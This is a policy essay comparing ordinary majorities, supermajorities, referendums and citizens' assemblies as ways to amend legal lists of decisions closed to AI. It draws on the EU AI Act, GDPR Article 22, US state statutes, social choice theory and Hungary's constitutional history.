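# Who should be able to change the list of decisions closed to AI: supermajorities, referendums and citizens' assemblies compared

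## Which decisions are closed to AI today, and who can change the list?

Lawmakers in several places have closed certain decisions to AI. In California, only a licensed clinician may deny health insurance coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary. In Illinois, a therapist may not let software make therapeutic decisions on its own. European Union law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone decide something as important as a loan application. The United States Congress has declared that carrying out a nuclear strike should require human action. These rules are in separate statutes, written to address different concerns.

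Whoever can change the rules that close decisions to AI controls which decisions it may take over. AI systems improve quickly, so a decision that looked too risky to hand over in 2024 may look different in 2030, and new uses appear that the drafters did not foresee. Almost everywhere, the ordinary legislature can currently change these rules by its ordinary procedure. Hardly any of the rules has its own amendment procedure. Constitutions often do, and they offer several models: larger majorities, repeated votes, referendums and, more recently, assemblies of citizens drawn by lot.

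### What counts as a reserved decision

A reserved decision is a kind of decision that the law requires a person or a body of people, rather than an AI system, to make. All the reserved decisions in a legal system make up its reserved list, even if they are set out in separate legal texts. Adding a kind of decision to the list closes it to AI, and removing it opens it again.

When a decision is reserved for humans, the law settles only who makes it. Someone must still rule on the insurance claim, for example. A ban on a harmful product is different. When EU law forbids the sale of software that makes fake nude pictures of real people without their consent, no human takes over the job, because nobody is supposed to do it.

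Requiring a person to check an AI's output is weaker than reserving the decision for a person. The AI produces the answer, and the person approves, corrects or stops it. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since a clerk who approves every output has decided very little. Illinois's 2025 therapy statute contains both kinds of rule. A licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, but may let it draft a treatment plan that the professional reviews and approves.

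A ban on building a kind of AI applies at an earlier stage than a ban on using AI for certain decisions. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would apply whatever the system's intended use.

Writers on AI governance often call all of these "red lines". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* defines them in the usual way, as "specific boundaries that AI systems must not cross", and adds that most come from soft law or self-regulation. A company can remove a red line it set for itself without anyone else's agreement, so the question of who may change the list is mainly about law.

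Some scholars would extend the list to the governance of AI itself. Under American administrative law, Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests by analogy that humans might have to set critical risk thresholds or the terms for autonomous military AI themselves, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that did so. He calls this a preliminary sketch and leaves open which body would define those areas.

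### Existing rules and who controls them

The broadest rule reserving decisions for humans is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition on such decisions and held that a credit score is itself one when a lender relies heavily on it.

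The exceptions to Article 22 let companies, lawmakers and individuals open decisions to automation. A company may automate a decision where a contract makes that necessary. The EU or any member state may authorise automation by a law with suitable safeguards, so a national parliament can open a kind of decision at home by ordinary statute. An individual can waive the protection by explicit consent. Changing the article itself takes EU legislation. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a change that would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament was still working on this data protection proposal when it voted on the AI rules in June 2026, according to its *AI Act* press release on that vote.

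The American rule on nuclear weapons is much weaker. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A statement of policy creates no offence and gives a court little to enforce. The declaration also doesn't prohibit AI from analysing and advising before the president gives the order. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied funds for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not enact it. Congress writes a new defence authorisation act every year, so it has a yearly chance to strengthen or drop the declaration.

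State legislatures have written some of the most precise rules reserving decisions for humans. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and leaves that decision to a licensed physician or other competent clinician. Illinois enforces its therapy rule with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Either legislature can amend its statute by majority vote with the governor's signature. California's voters can also pass laws directly by ballot initiative, and Congress could override both statutes with a federal law.

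A single official can block an addition to the list. In 2025 majorities in both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and overriding him would have required two thirds of each chamber.

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, mostly covers products or practices, though at first it looks like the closest thing to a reserved list in a single text. The original version, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, had eight entries, and legislators added two more in 2026.

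| Entry in Article 5(1) | What it prohibits | Decision or product? |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (b) Manipulation and exploitation | AI that distorts behaviour through deception, or through a person's age, disability or hardship, and causes significant harm | Product or practice |
| (c) Social scoring | Scoring people on conduct or personality where this leads to unrelated or disproportionate ill-treatment | Mixed: it removes one basis for decisions |
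| (d) Crime prediction | Assessing someone's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality | Close to a reserved decision: AI may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts |
| (e) Face databases | Building them by untargeted scraping of images | Product |
| (f) Emotion inference | Use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Practice |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | Sorting individuals by race, beliefs or sexual orientation, for example | Practice |
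| (h) Live biometric identification | Police use in public places, outside three permitted aims | Practice, with a reserved decision attached |
| (ba), (bb) Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | AI that generates or manipulates either | Product |

Under paragraph 3 of the article, which applies to point (h), no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may rest solely on the output of a live biometric identification system. This is the article's clearest reserved decision. The same paragraph requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to authorise each police use of such a system, normally in advance. Each member state chooses whether to allow this use, within the EU's limits, and may adopt stricter rules. Elsewhere the Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions, because one of its purposes is a single European market.

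Article 5 is therefore good evidence about the procedure for amending a list of AI prohibitions, but weaker evidence about the politics of reserved decisions. A product ban mostly burdens the people who make and sell the product, whereas a reserved decision burdens every employer, insurer or public agency that wants to automate it, and one of those agencies may belong to the government proposing the change.

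### Two lists in one Act

The AI Act contains a second list, Annex III, with a very different amendment rule. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act allows these uses but places duties on the makers and users of the AI systems, including human oversight. Deleting an entry would end those duties for that use, but it would not open a new decision to AI, because the Act already allowed the use under supervision.

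Article 5 "may only be modified through a legislative amendment", according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission must propose the change, and Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, must then approve it. At first reading, Parliament needs a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

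The Commission may amend Annex III without any of this by adopting a delegated act. This is a legal measure that it adopts itself under a power granted by the legislators. Article 5 is different because the EU's founding treaties let legislators delegate power only over the "non-essential" elements of a law. The Union's outright bans are essential elements, and the AI Act's list of delegated powers does not include Article 5.

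artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* limits the Commission's delegated power to change the list. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It may remove a use only if the system no longer poses significant risks and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection. Adding an area requires a new law. After the Commission adopts an act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. Either can also revoke the delegated power at any time.

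If Parliament and the Council do nothing, the Article 5 list stays as it is, but a change the Commission makes by delegated act takes effect. Under the treaties, objecting to a delegated act requires a majority of all members of Parliament, 361 of 720, or a qualified majority in the Council. An act that deleted a high-risk use could therefore take effect even if Parliament voted 300 to 200 against it.

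This is still untested on Annex III. The 2026 amendment moved the start of Article 7, along with the high-risk rules it belongs to, to 2 December 2027. The Commission's delegated power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Both lists fall under a review clause, which the European Commission's *Article 112* page reproduces. Once a year the Commission must assess whether either list needs amending and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider new areas for Annex III. It must propose amendments "if necessary", but the Commission decides whether they are necessary, and the clause doesn't require anyone to vote on the lists.

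### How the EU added two prohibitions in 2026

The first annual review, which reached the Council on 20 May 2026, was cautious. The European Commission would recommend a new prohibition only if an AI practice outside Article 5 undermined EU values or fundamental rights and other EU legislation left a gap. Most of the member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, largely because it had applied for only three months. A public consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than a tenth of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and most did not want any existing one removed.

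The Commission also sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and found that the existing bans on manipulation did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. For most other suggestions, the Commission chose further monitoring. One of these directly concerned decisions. A member state wanted Annex III to cover AI that public authorities use in granting driving or firearms licences, but the Commission found little evidence for the change.

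In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the AI Act that contained no new prohibitions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council introduced a ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material in its negotiating position of March 2026, and Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content at the same time. The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws therefore did not give it control of the list, because the other institutions could add prohibitions once it had proposed amending the Act for a different purpose.

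The European Parliament (2026) replaced its March amendments with a final position on 16 June, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the law was published on 24 July, eight months after the proposal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5 from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the new rule if its system's purpose is to produce the forbidden output, or if that output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to produce that output.

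The same regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Large companies had lobbied for a delay. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own finding that they were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The same vote that lengthened the list of prohibitions therefore also delayed the Act's main requirement for human oversight.

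Parliament's two lead negotiators described that vote differently. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right EPP group, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, of the liberal Renew group, said he was proud Parliament had fought for the ban. Members voted 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions, but those figures do not show how many wanted the ban, the delay or both.

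The 2026 amendment is encouraging because it shows that a legislature can notice a gap and close it within a year through ordinary legislation. But it was an easy test, since the practice had almost no public defenders and nobody tried to delete an existing prohibition. We can't tell from it how the same procedure would cope with a well-funded campaign to open a valuable decision to AI.

### The case for an ordinary majority

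The best-known argument for leaving the list to an ordinary majority is a theorem proved by the American mathematician Kenneth May in 1952. It shows that, for votes between two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must treat voters equally, so that the outcome stays the same if two people swap ballots. It must treat the options equally, so that if everyone switches sides, the result switches too. Finally, if the vote is tied and one person moves towards an option, that option must win.

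If it does not matter who cast which vote, only the totals count. If the options are treated equally, equal totals must produce a tie, because any other result would favour one option for its name alone. And if one voter's change of mind is enough to break a tie, the option with even one extra vote must win.

A two-thirds rule fails the condition of equal options. If 60 of 100 legislators want to open a decision to AI and 40 want to keep it closed, it stays closed and the 40 prevail. The theorem shows that anyone who defends such a rule has to explain why the existing list should be favored. There may well be a good explanation, for instance that mistakes in one direction are harder to undo.

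A second argument for letting an ordinary majority change the list is that it can correct mistakes at the next opportunity. Legislators who draw up a list today know little about the AI systems of five years from now, so they will close some decisions needlessly and overlook others. Ordinary majority rule also gives each generation of voters the same power as the last. Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, lets a past majority's choice stand even when a present majority opposes it.

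Public opinion may also change. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, surveyed 589 US residents about 100 ways of using or treating AI, including letting it determine criminal sentences. Their collective judgements ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, which gives some support for regulating by list rather than by a single general rule. People with more personal experience of AI tended to accept more uses. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that experience changes minds; people who like AI may use it more. But if experience does make people more accepting, a list that is hard to amend will increasingly differ from what the public wants.

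These arguments prove less than they seem to. May's theorem covers a choice between two options, but there are often three: close a decision to AI, allow AI with a human check, or leave the decision open. With three options, a majority can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so the order of voting may settle the outcome. The theorem also doesn't cover bundles such as the EU's 2026 package, or show that the majority is right. It gives no extra weight to the people a reservation protects, such as benefit claimants or criminal defendants, who may be few.

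Real legislatures do not quite follow May's rule either. The Council of the EU decides by a supermajority, most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, and a governor's veto can defeat a bill that has majority support. Defenders of the status quo are therefore defending ordinary legislation, including its existing obstacles.

### Four alternatives and three tests

Under a legislative supermajority rule, elected representatives decide, but a change needs more than a simple majority, such as three fifths or two thirds of the votes. In a multi-step amendment, they must pass the same change several times, often with an election or a waiting period in between. In a referendum, the whole electorate votes on the change, sometimes after a popular initiative in which citizens collect enough signatures to force a vote. In a citizens' assembly, a group of residents, usually 50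 to 200, drawn by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and then recommend or decide.

The details of a voting rule can matter as much as the choice between these bodies. In Parliament's vote in June 2026, 88 per cent of the votes for and against were in favour, enough to clear a two-thirds threshold. If abstentions had counted too, the share would have been just under 65 per cent and the law would have failed under that threshold. Lists of reserved decisions are too new to have much history, so evidence on such details comes mostly from constitutions and from bans on other technologies. Evidence about how a voting rule works carries over better than evidence that depends on what people were voting about.

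The first test is legitimacy. This can mean a body's moral right to decide, or it can mean people's willingness to accept a decision even when they lose, which surveys and experiments can study. A body may have one kind of legitimacy without the other.

The second test is resistance to capture. A government or faction captures a body when it gains enough control over the body's membership, agenda or information to make its decisions serve the captor. A government that hopes to save money by automating benefit decisions, for example, has a motive to attempt this. The third test is resistance to lobbying by AI developers, who work from outside through argument, access, campaign money or advertising. A body can be protected from one of these dangers and still be exposed to the other. Members of a citizens' assembly have no election campaigns for a company to fund, but whoever chooses the experts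 who brief them could control the information they receive.

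## What does a legislative supermajority protect, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to make a reserved list harder to change is to leave it with the legislature and require more votes for a change. This needs no new body or referendum. Many constitutions work this way. Germany's requires two thirds of all members in both chambers for an amendment, and Bulgaria's requires three quarters of a single chamber. A legislature that wanted the same protection for its AI rules would usually have to write the requirement into the constitution, because a simple majority could repeal a requirement set by ordinary law and then change the list.

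### How a higher threshold works

In a chamber of 100 members where everyone votes, a two-thirds rule requires 67 votes for a change, so any 34 members can stop it. This blocking minority can keep what already exists, whether wise or foolish, but cannot pass anything itself.

A supermajority rule can block additions to the list as well as removals. Suppose the list omits dismissals from work, and 60 members want to close them to AI but fall short of the required majority. Dismissals then stay open to AI, and the rule protects the employer who wants software to do the firing rather than human judgement. The difficulty of adding to the list matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the existing lists are short and many uses of AI are too new for anyone to have considered them.

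Members of a blocking minority who have no strong view on dismissals may also withhold their votes until they get something else they want, such as a tax break for their region. The EU's 2026 amendment already combined a popular ban with a delay that industry wanted. The more votes a change needs, the more its sponsors must offer, which makes such packages more likely.

The legislators who can block a change may also represent very few people. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can stop it. The late Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2 per cent of the population could prevent an amendment, and said "It ought to be hard, but not that hard," as Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* recounts. That share is roughly half the population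 of the 13 smallest states.

### Weighing harm against the cost of agreement

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, sets out the classic theory of where to set a threshold. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person who must choose a voting rule before she knows which proposals will come up. She expects two kinds of cost, and both depend on the share of the group that has to agree.

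Buchanan and Tullock use the term "external costs" for the harm a person suffers from other people's decisions. These costs are highest if any single person can decide for everyone. They fall as the share of people who must agree rises, because fewer proposals can pass against a given person's will. They reach zero under unanimity, the subject of the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, because each person can veto whatever would hurt them.

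Reaching agreement also takes time and bargaining. This burden rises with the required share of votes, slowly at first and then steeply, because each remaining holdout can demand large concessions when nearly everyone must agree. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe this burden as the only rational economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

As the threshold rises, the sum of expected harm and the cost of agreement typically falls and then rises again. The best threshold is where that sum is lowest. Suppose that going from 60 votes to 67 lowers the expected harm by 8 units and raises the cost of agreement by 6. The higher threshold is then worth having. If going on to 75 votes lowers the harm by another 6 units but adds 12 to the cost of agreement, the chamber should stop at 67.

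On this reasoning, a threshold of one half has no special status, and the best threshold varies by decision. It is higher where the possible harm is grave and permanent. A reserved list may contain both the launch of nuclear weapons and the approval of a therapist's treatment plan, so on this theory a single threshold for the whole list is hard to justify.

The harm curve reaches zero only if blocking a proposal hurts nobody, which is a weak point in the theory because it often does hurt someone. A patient may wait months for a human reviewer when an AI could have approved the treatment in a minute, and a worker may lose her job to a software error because a proposal to close dismissals to AI fell a few votes short. Buchanan and Tullock partly recognize this, writing that a failure to act together leaves in place a harm that joint action would have removed. But their chooser expects people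 to bargain their way to joint action, and real legislatures often fail to do so.

### When a simple majority serves a voter best

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae assumed that a voter loses equally when a proposal she opposes passes and when one she supports fails. He proposed that simple majority rule gives her the lowest chance of losing, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year.

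The result holds if she doesn't know which side she will be on, she is no more likely than anyone else to be for or against a proposal, and the two kinds of loss are equally bad. If 60 people in 100 favour a proposal, passing it disappoints 40 people and blocking it disappoints 60. Since she could be any of the hundred, her chance of disappointment is 40 per cent if the proposal passes and 60 per cent if it is blocked. The larger side's choice gives her better odds at every possible split, so a rule that always follows the larger side does best overall.

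The condition that both losses are equally bad matters most for AI. Suppose an unwanted change hurts each opponent *w* times as much as an unwanted refusal hurts each supporter. If a share *s* of voters is in favour, passing the proposal does less damage than blocking it when *s* > *w*(1 − *s*), or equivalently when *s* > *w*/(1 + *w*). Each threshold therefore corresponds to a particular judgement about the size of *w*.

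| Threshold | Votes needed out of 100 | Votes that can block | Value of *w* that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Three fifths | 60 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 26 | 3 |

A two-thirds rule makes sense if making a change hurts its opponents about twice as much as refusing it hurts its supporters. Handing criminal sentencing to AI might well meet that standard, because a defendant could lose years of her life, while supporters of the change would mostly miss out on some savings. Letting AI settle small parking fines probably would not meet it. Nobody has measured these ratios, and the ratio for removing a decision from the list could differ from the ratio for adding one.

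Rae also assumes that a voter is equally likely to end up on either side, which isn't true of everyone a reservation protects. Benefit claimants know quite well whether software will be judging their claims or somebody else's. This seems to favour a supermajority, but only for a minority big enough to block. A group with 5 per cent of the seats would still need allies to stop a change under any threshold in the table.

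### Cycling, and why 64 per cent can stop it

Majorities can prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) notes that a society with such preferences might face continuous change, which here would mean a law that never settles.

Three equal blocs of legislators are enough to produce a voting cycle. The first bloc prefers closing a decision to AI, then allowing AI with a human check, then leaving the decision open. The second prefers the human check, then an open decision, then a closed one. The third prefers an open decision, then a closed one, then the check. Two blocs prefer closed to checked, two prefer checked to open, and two prefer open to closed, so two thirds of the chamber would vote to replace whichever option is law.

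A threshold above two thirds prevents a cycle among three options. Completing the cycle takes three votes, and a legislator with consistent preferences can be on the winning side in at most two of them. The three winning shares therefore add up to at most 200%, so they cannot all exceed two thirds. By the same argument, preventing a cycle among four options requires a threshold above three quarters, and preventing one among ten requires a threshold above nine tenths. A guarantee that holds for any set of opinions soon requires near-unanimity, which makes the list very hard to change.

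*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that a 64 per cent majority is enough, however many options there are, if the voters meet certain assumptions. In the simplest version, policy has several dimensions, such as how many decisions to close and how strict a human check should be. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closest to it. The electorate is large, and its ideal policies cluster around a single peak and thin out smoothly in every direction (technically, the logarithm of their density is concave). An electorate split into separate camps does not meet this last assumption.

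The "mean voter" is the position found by averaging all the voters' ideal policies. Under these assumptions, any straight cut through that position leaves at least 1/*e* of the voters, or about 37 per cent, on each side. The voters who prefer a new policy to the old one all lie on one side of a cut. If the new policy wins 64 per cent of the vote, that side must include the mean voter, because a side without her could hold at most about 63 per cent. Every successful change therefore brings the law closer to her ideal policy. The law can never return to where it started, and once it reaches her ideal policy, no proposal can defeat it.

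The result's assumptions tend to fail in legislatures with disciplined parties. The three blocs described above would keep cycling under a 64 per cent rule, since each change wins 66.7 per cent of the votes. AI policy may not yet divide legislators along party lines everywhere, and the result offers some reassurance as long as opinion stays spread out. Even then, the law may remain well short of the mean voter's ideal, because a proposal that would bring it closer can still fall short of 64 per cent.

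### Do supermajorities make better laws?

The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that a high threshold also improves what people propose. Their book *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013) defends the strict process for making and amending the US Constitution. The sponsors of a measure that needs two thirds usually have to win over some opponents, whose objections weed out narrow or partisan provisions. People who cannot easily repeal a rule, and don't know who will be in power in twenty years, also have a reason to write one they could live with in opposition. McGinnis and Rappaport conclude that provisions which passed this test are probably good, and that judges should apply them as written until a similar consensus changes them. They concede that the original process failed badly by leaving out women and most Black Americans.

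This argument gives only limited support to protecting AI reservations this way, because it favours rules that a supermajority has adopted, and California's and Illinois's reservations needed only ordinary majorities to pass. If either state now required a two-thirds vote to change them, it would protect them from the kind of vote that created them, without the filtering that is supposed to justify the protection. By McGinnis and Rappaport's reasoning, the legislature should first readopt the list by a two-thirds vote.

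In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues against supermajority rules. She traces them back to bodies such as the medieval conclaves that elected popes, where they replaced unanimity and made decisions easier. People have relied on them to restrain majorities only in the last two centuries or so, and she thinks they do this poorly. They give a veto to any minority that is large enough, not just the vulnerable ones that defenders want to protect, and powerful groups can use it to resist redistribution or new rights. American senators opposed civil rights laws with the filibuster, which blocks a vote unless a supermajority agrees to end debate.

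Schwartzberg's examples also show how narrowly a change can fail. Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights for women, by well over two thirds. Thirty-five states then ratified it, three short of the number required, and by her count it failed by seven votes in three state senates. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported a new electoral system, but the government had required 60 per cent.

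Schwartzberg's deeper objection is that a democracy should presume its citizens' judgements have equal merit. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote for the existing law has as much effect as two votes against it, which she considers an affront to the people whose votes count for less. She allows exceptions for juries and for a narrow set of civil and political rights that protect people's ability to form critical judgements. The exception for rights might cover some reserved decisions, such as a rule that only humans may disqualify a candidate from an election, but it would be hard to extend to a rule about insurance claims.

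One reply, made in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, is that a supermajority rule meets May's condition that voters be treated equally. The rule gives the advantage to an option, the status quo, which any voter may turn out to prefer. That seems right for a single vote, but it is less convincing if the same people want change year after year, because the disadvantage then always falls on them.

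The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, finds an inconsistency in Schwartzberg's argument. She grants that people need fairly stable laws to plan their lives, and the arrangement she prefers favours the status quo, as a supermajority rule does. For constitutional amendments, she would have the legislature vote by simple majority twice, with a delay between the votes, followed by ratification. Posner is right that this too makes change harder. Schwartzberg prefers it because good judgement takes deliberation and time to develop. A delay provides that time, while a higher threshold only changes how many votes are needed.

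She also objects that thresholds are arbitrary, with no clear reason to choose 60 per cent over 70. In principle, the ratio of harms could determine the threshold, but people who want to open a decision to AI will estimate that ratio very differently from people who want to keep it closed.

Strict thresholds can also shift power from legislatures to courts. In Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution*, a critic of McGinnis and Rappaport argues that the real problem with the US Constitution is that it is nearly impossible to amend. When legislators cannot change a text, people turn to the courts to reinterpret it. McGinnis and Rappaport think the causation also runs the other way, because judges who update a constitution themselves remove the pressure to amend it. The EU's Court of Justice has already widened one AI reservation by interpretation, in the SCHUFA case on credit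 scores. EU legislators can reverse that reading with new legislation, but if they needed a much larger majority to do so, judges would in practice have more control over the list.

### Do strict rules reduce amendment?

All of this assumes that a higher threshold makes change rarer. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned that in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), using data on 790 past and present constitutions. They tested several features of the amendment rule, including the size of the majority, the number of bodies that must approve and whether more than one session must vote. None had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions, and higher thresholds were associated with slightly more frequent amendment.

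A country's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, which Ginsburg and Melton call its amendment culture, did predict amendment. They had no survey of those attitudes across countries, so they measured them by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Britain fits the general idea. Xenophon Contiades and Alkmene Fotiadou note in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that its Parliament can change constitutional rules by ordinary law, but custom and self-restraint hold politicians back. They doubt, however, that one number can capture a culture.

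In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2021) reached the opposite conclusion using 94 democracies. He gave each constitution a rigidity score by adding up the approval thresholds of the elected bodies that must agree to an amendment. A simple majority in one chamber adds 0.5, and so does a referendum. Greece scores 1.10 because it requires votes in two successive parliaments, one by three fifths and one by a simple majority. Where two chambers must agree, the score is higher the more their party compositions differ, which raises Germany's two-thirds requirement to about 0.86. Smaller hurdles, such as a quorum, add 0.01 each.

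The rigidity scores run from 0.5 to 1.51 and average 0.88, and the average country amended its constitution about once every four years. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on rigidity tended to amend less often, by about a third of a standard deviation. Chance alone would very rarely produce a relationship that strong (p = 0.0003), but rigidity by itself accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment frequency between countries.

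Tsebelis then argued that an average is the wrong thing to focus on, because a strict rule can prevent amendments but a loose one cannot cause them. India and Spain have similarly flexible rules by his measure, yet India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often. He therefore predicted that flexible constitutions would differ widely in how often they change, while rigid ones would all change rarely. He asked country experts to classify amendments as insignificant, significant or exceptional. The data matched his prediction, more closely for important amendments than for amendments in general.

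The studies disagree partly because Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where rulers may ignore the written procedure, while Tsebelis counted only the years in which a country was democratic. Ginsburg and Melton also entered each feature of the amendment rule into their analysis separately, although countries with one strict requirement tend to relax another. Among the countries Tsebelis studied, 89 per cent of those where a single body must approve an amendment require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52 per cent of those where three bodies must approve. Looking only at a low threshold can therefore make a strict procedure seem lenient.

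The measure of culture is also doubtful. Countries often carry their old amendment rule over into a new constitution, so a low rate of past amendment may reflect the rule more than any attitude. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes American amendment culture as fossilised on this measure, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state legislature, and several attempts failed because a single state did not consent. The lack of amendments therefore reflects the unanimity rule more than American attitudes in the 1780s. Tarabar and Young (2020), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, found that the measure no longer reliably predicted amendment once they controlled for other cultural traits, such as individualism.

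Tsebelis has the stronger argument, though his study has limits too. When a constitution allows several amendment procedures, his score is based mainly on the one it lists first, even if politicians prefer another. Countries also choose their own rules, so a nation that dislikes constitutional change may adopt a strict procedure but would have made few amendments anyway. A stricter procedure should also let through fewer changes to a reserved list, but the size of the effect may differ because constitutions don't usually have an industry pressing for changes as its products improve. Neither study measured whether the failed amendments were good ones.

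Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, offers a reason why some constitutions change regularly despite an apparently high bar. The number of parties that must agree depends on the party system as well as the voting rule. A two-thirds rule forces several parties to cooperate in a chamber of five mid-sized parties, but a single party with two thirds of the seats can pass an amendment alone.

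### How one party in Hungary reached two thirds

Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two thirds of all its members can amend the constitution. In the April 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52.7 per cent of the party-list vote. That gave them 263 of the 386 seats, or 68 per cent, five more than they needed to amend the constitution.

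The electoral system produced the difference. Of the 386 seats, 176 belonged to individual constituencies, each of which elected only one candidate. The opposition had split between the Socialists, the far right and a new green party, and Fidesz and its ally won 173 of the 176. The other seats came from party lists, which partly compensated the losers but not enough to keep the winners below two thirds.

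In 2010 the new majority immediately changed how Constitutional Court judges were nominated, so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, the majority took away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. In April 2011 it adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44, while most of the opposition stayed away. It also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and in 2013 barred it from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

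An earlier government had tried to prevent something like this. In 1994 a coalition of Socialists and liberals won 72 per cent of the seats with almost the same share of the vote as Fidesz won in 2010. The coalition did not impose its own constitution, and in 1995 parliament added a clause that required four fifths of members to approve the procedure for drafting a new one. But a two-thirds vote was enough to delete the clause, and the Fidesz majority deleted it in July 2010. The contrast between the two governments supports Ginsburg and Melton's view that political habits matter. The deletion also shows that if changing a reserved list requires a special majority, removing that requirement must take the same majority. Otherwise a smaller majority can remove the requirement first and then change the list.

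Fidesz then used the same threshold to bind its successors. Hungary's "cardinal laws" are statutes that parliament can change only with a two-thirds vote of the members present. According to Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (2026), Fidesz passed several hundred of them, including laws on farmland, the central bank and the State Audit Office. If a two-thirds rule protected the reserved list, a government that briefly held two thirds of the seats could open benefit decisions to AI, and a successor with 60 per cent could not close them again.

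### What the 2026 election changed

OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, ended 16 years of Fidesz government and won a two-thirds majority of its own. The size of the majority mattered because with an ordinary one Tisza could have done little about the constitution or the cardinal laws.

Tisza moved as fast as Fidesz had. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively to Orbán and will also bind Magyar, according to Bayer's *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (2026). On 13 July parliament passed another amendment by 139 votes to 6, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). It lets parliament remove a president who refuses to sign a constitutional amendment into force, and it sets a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional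 Court judges. Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote and called the measure anti-democratic. The amendment targeted President Tamás Sulyok, whom critics saw as an Orbán loyalist, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Stan's *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria* (2026) reports that Magyar now also wants a new constitution.

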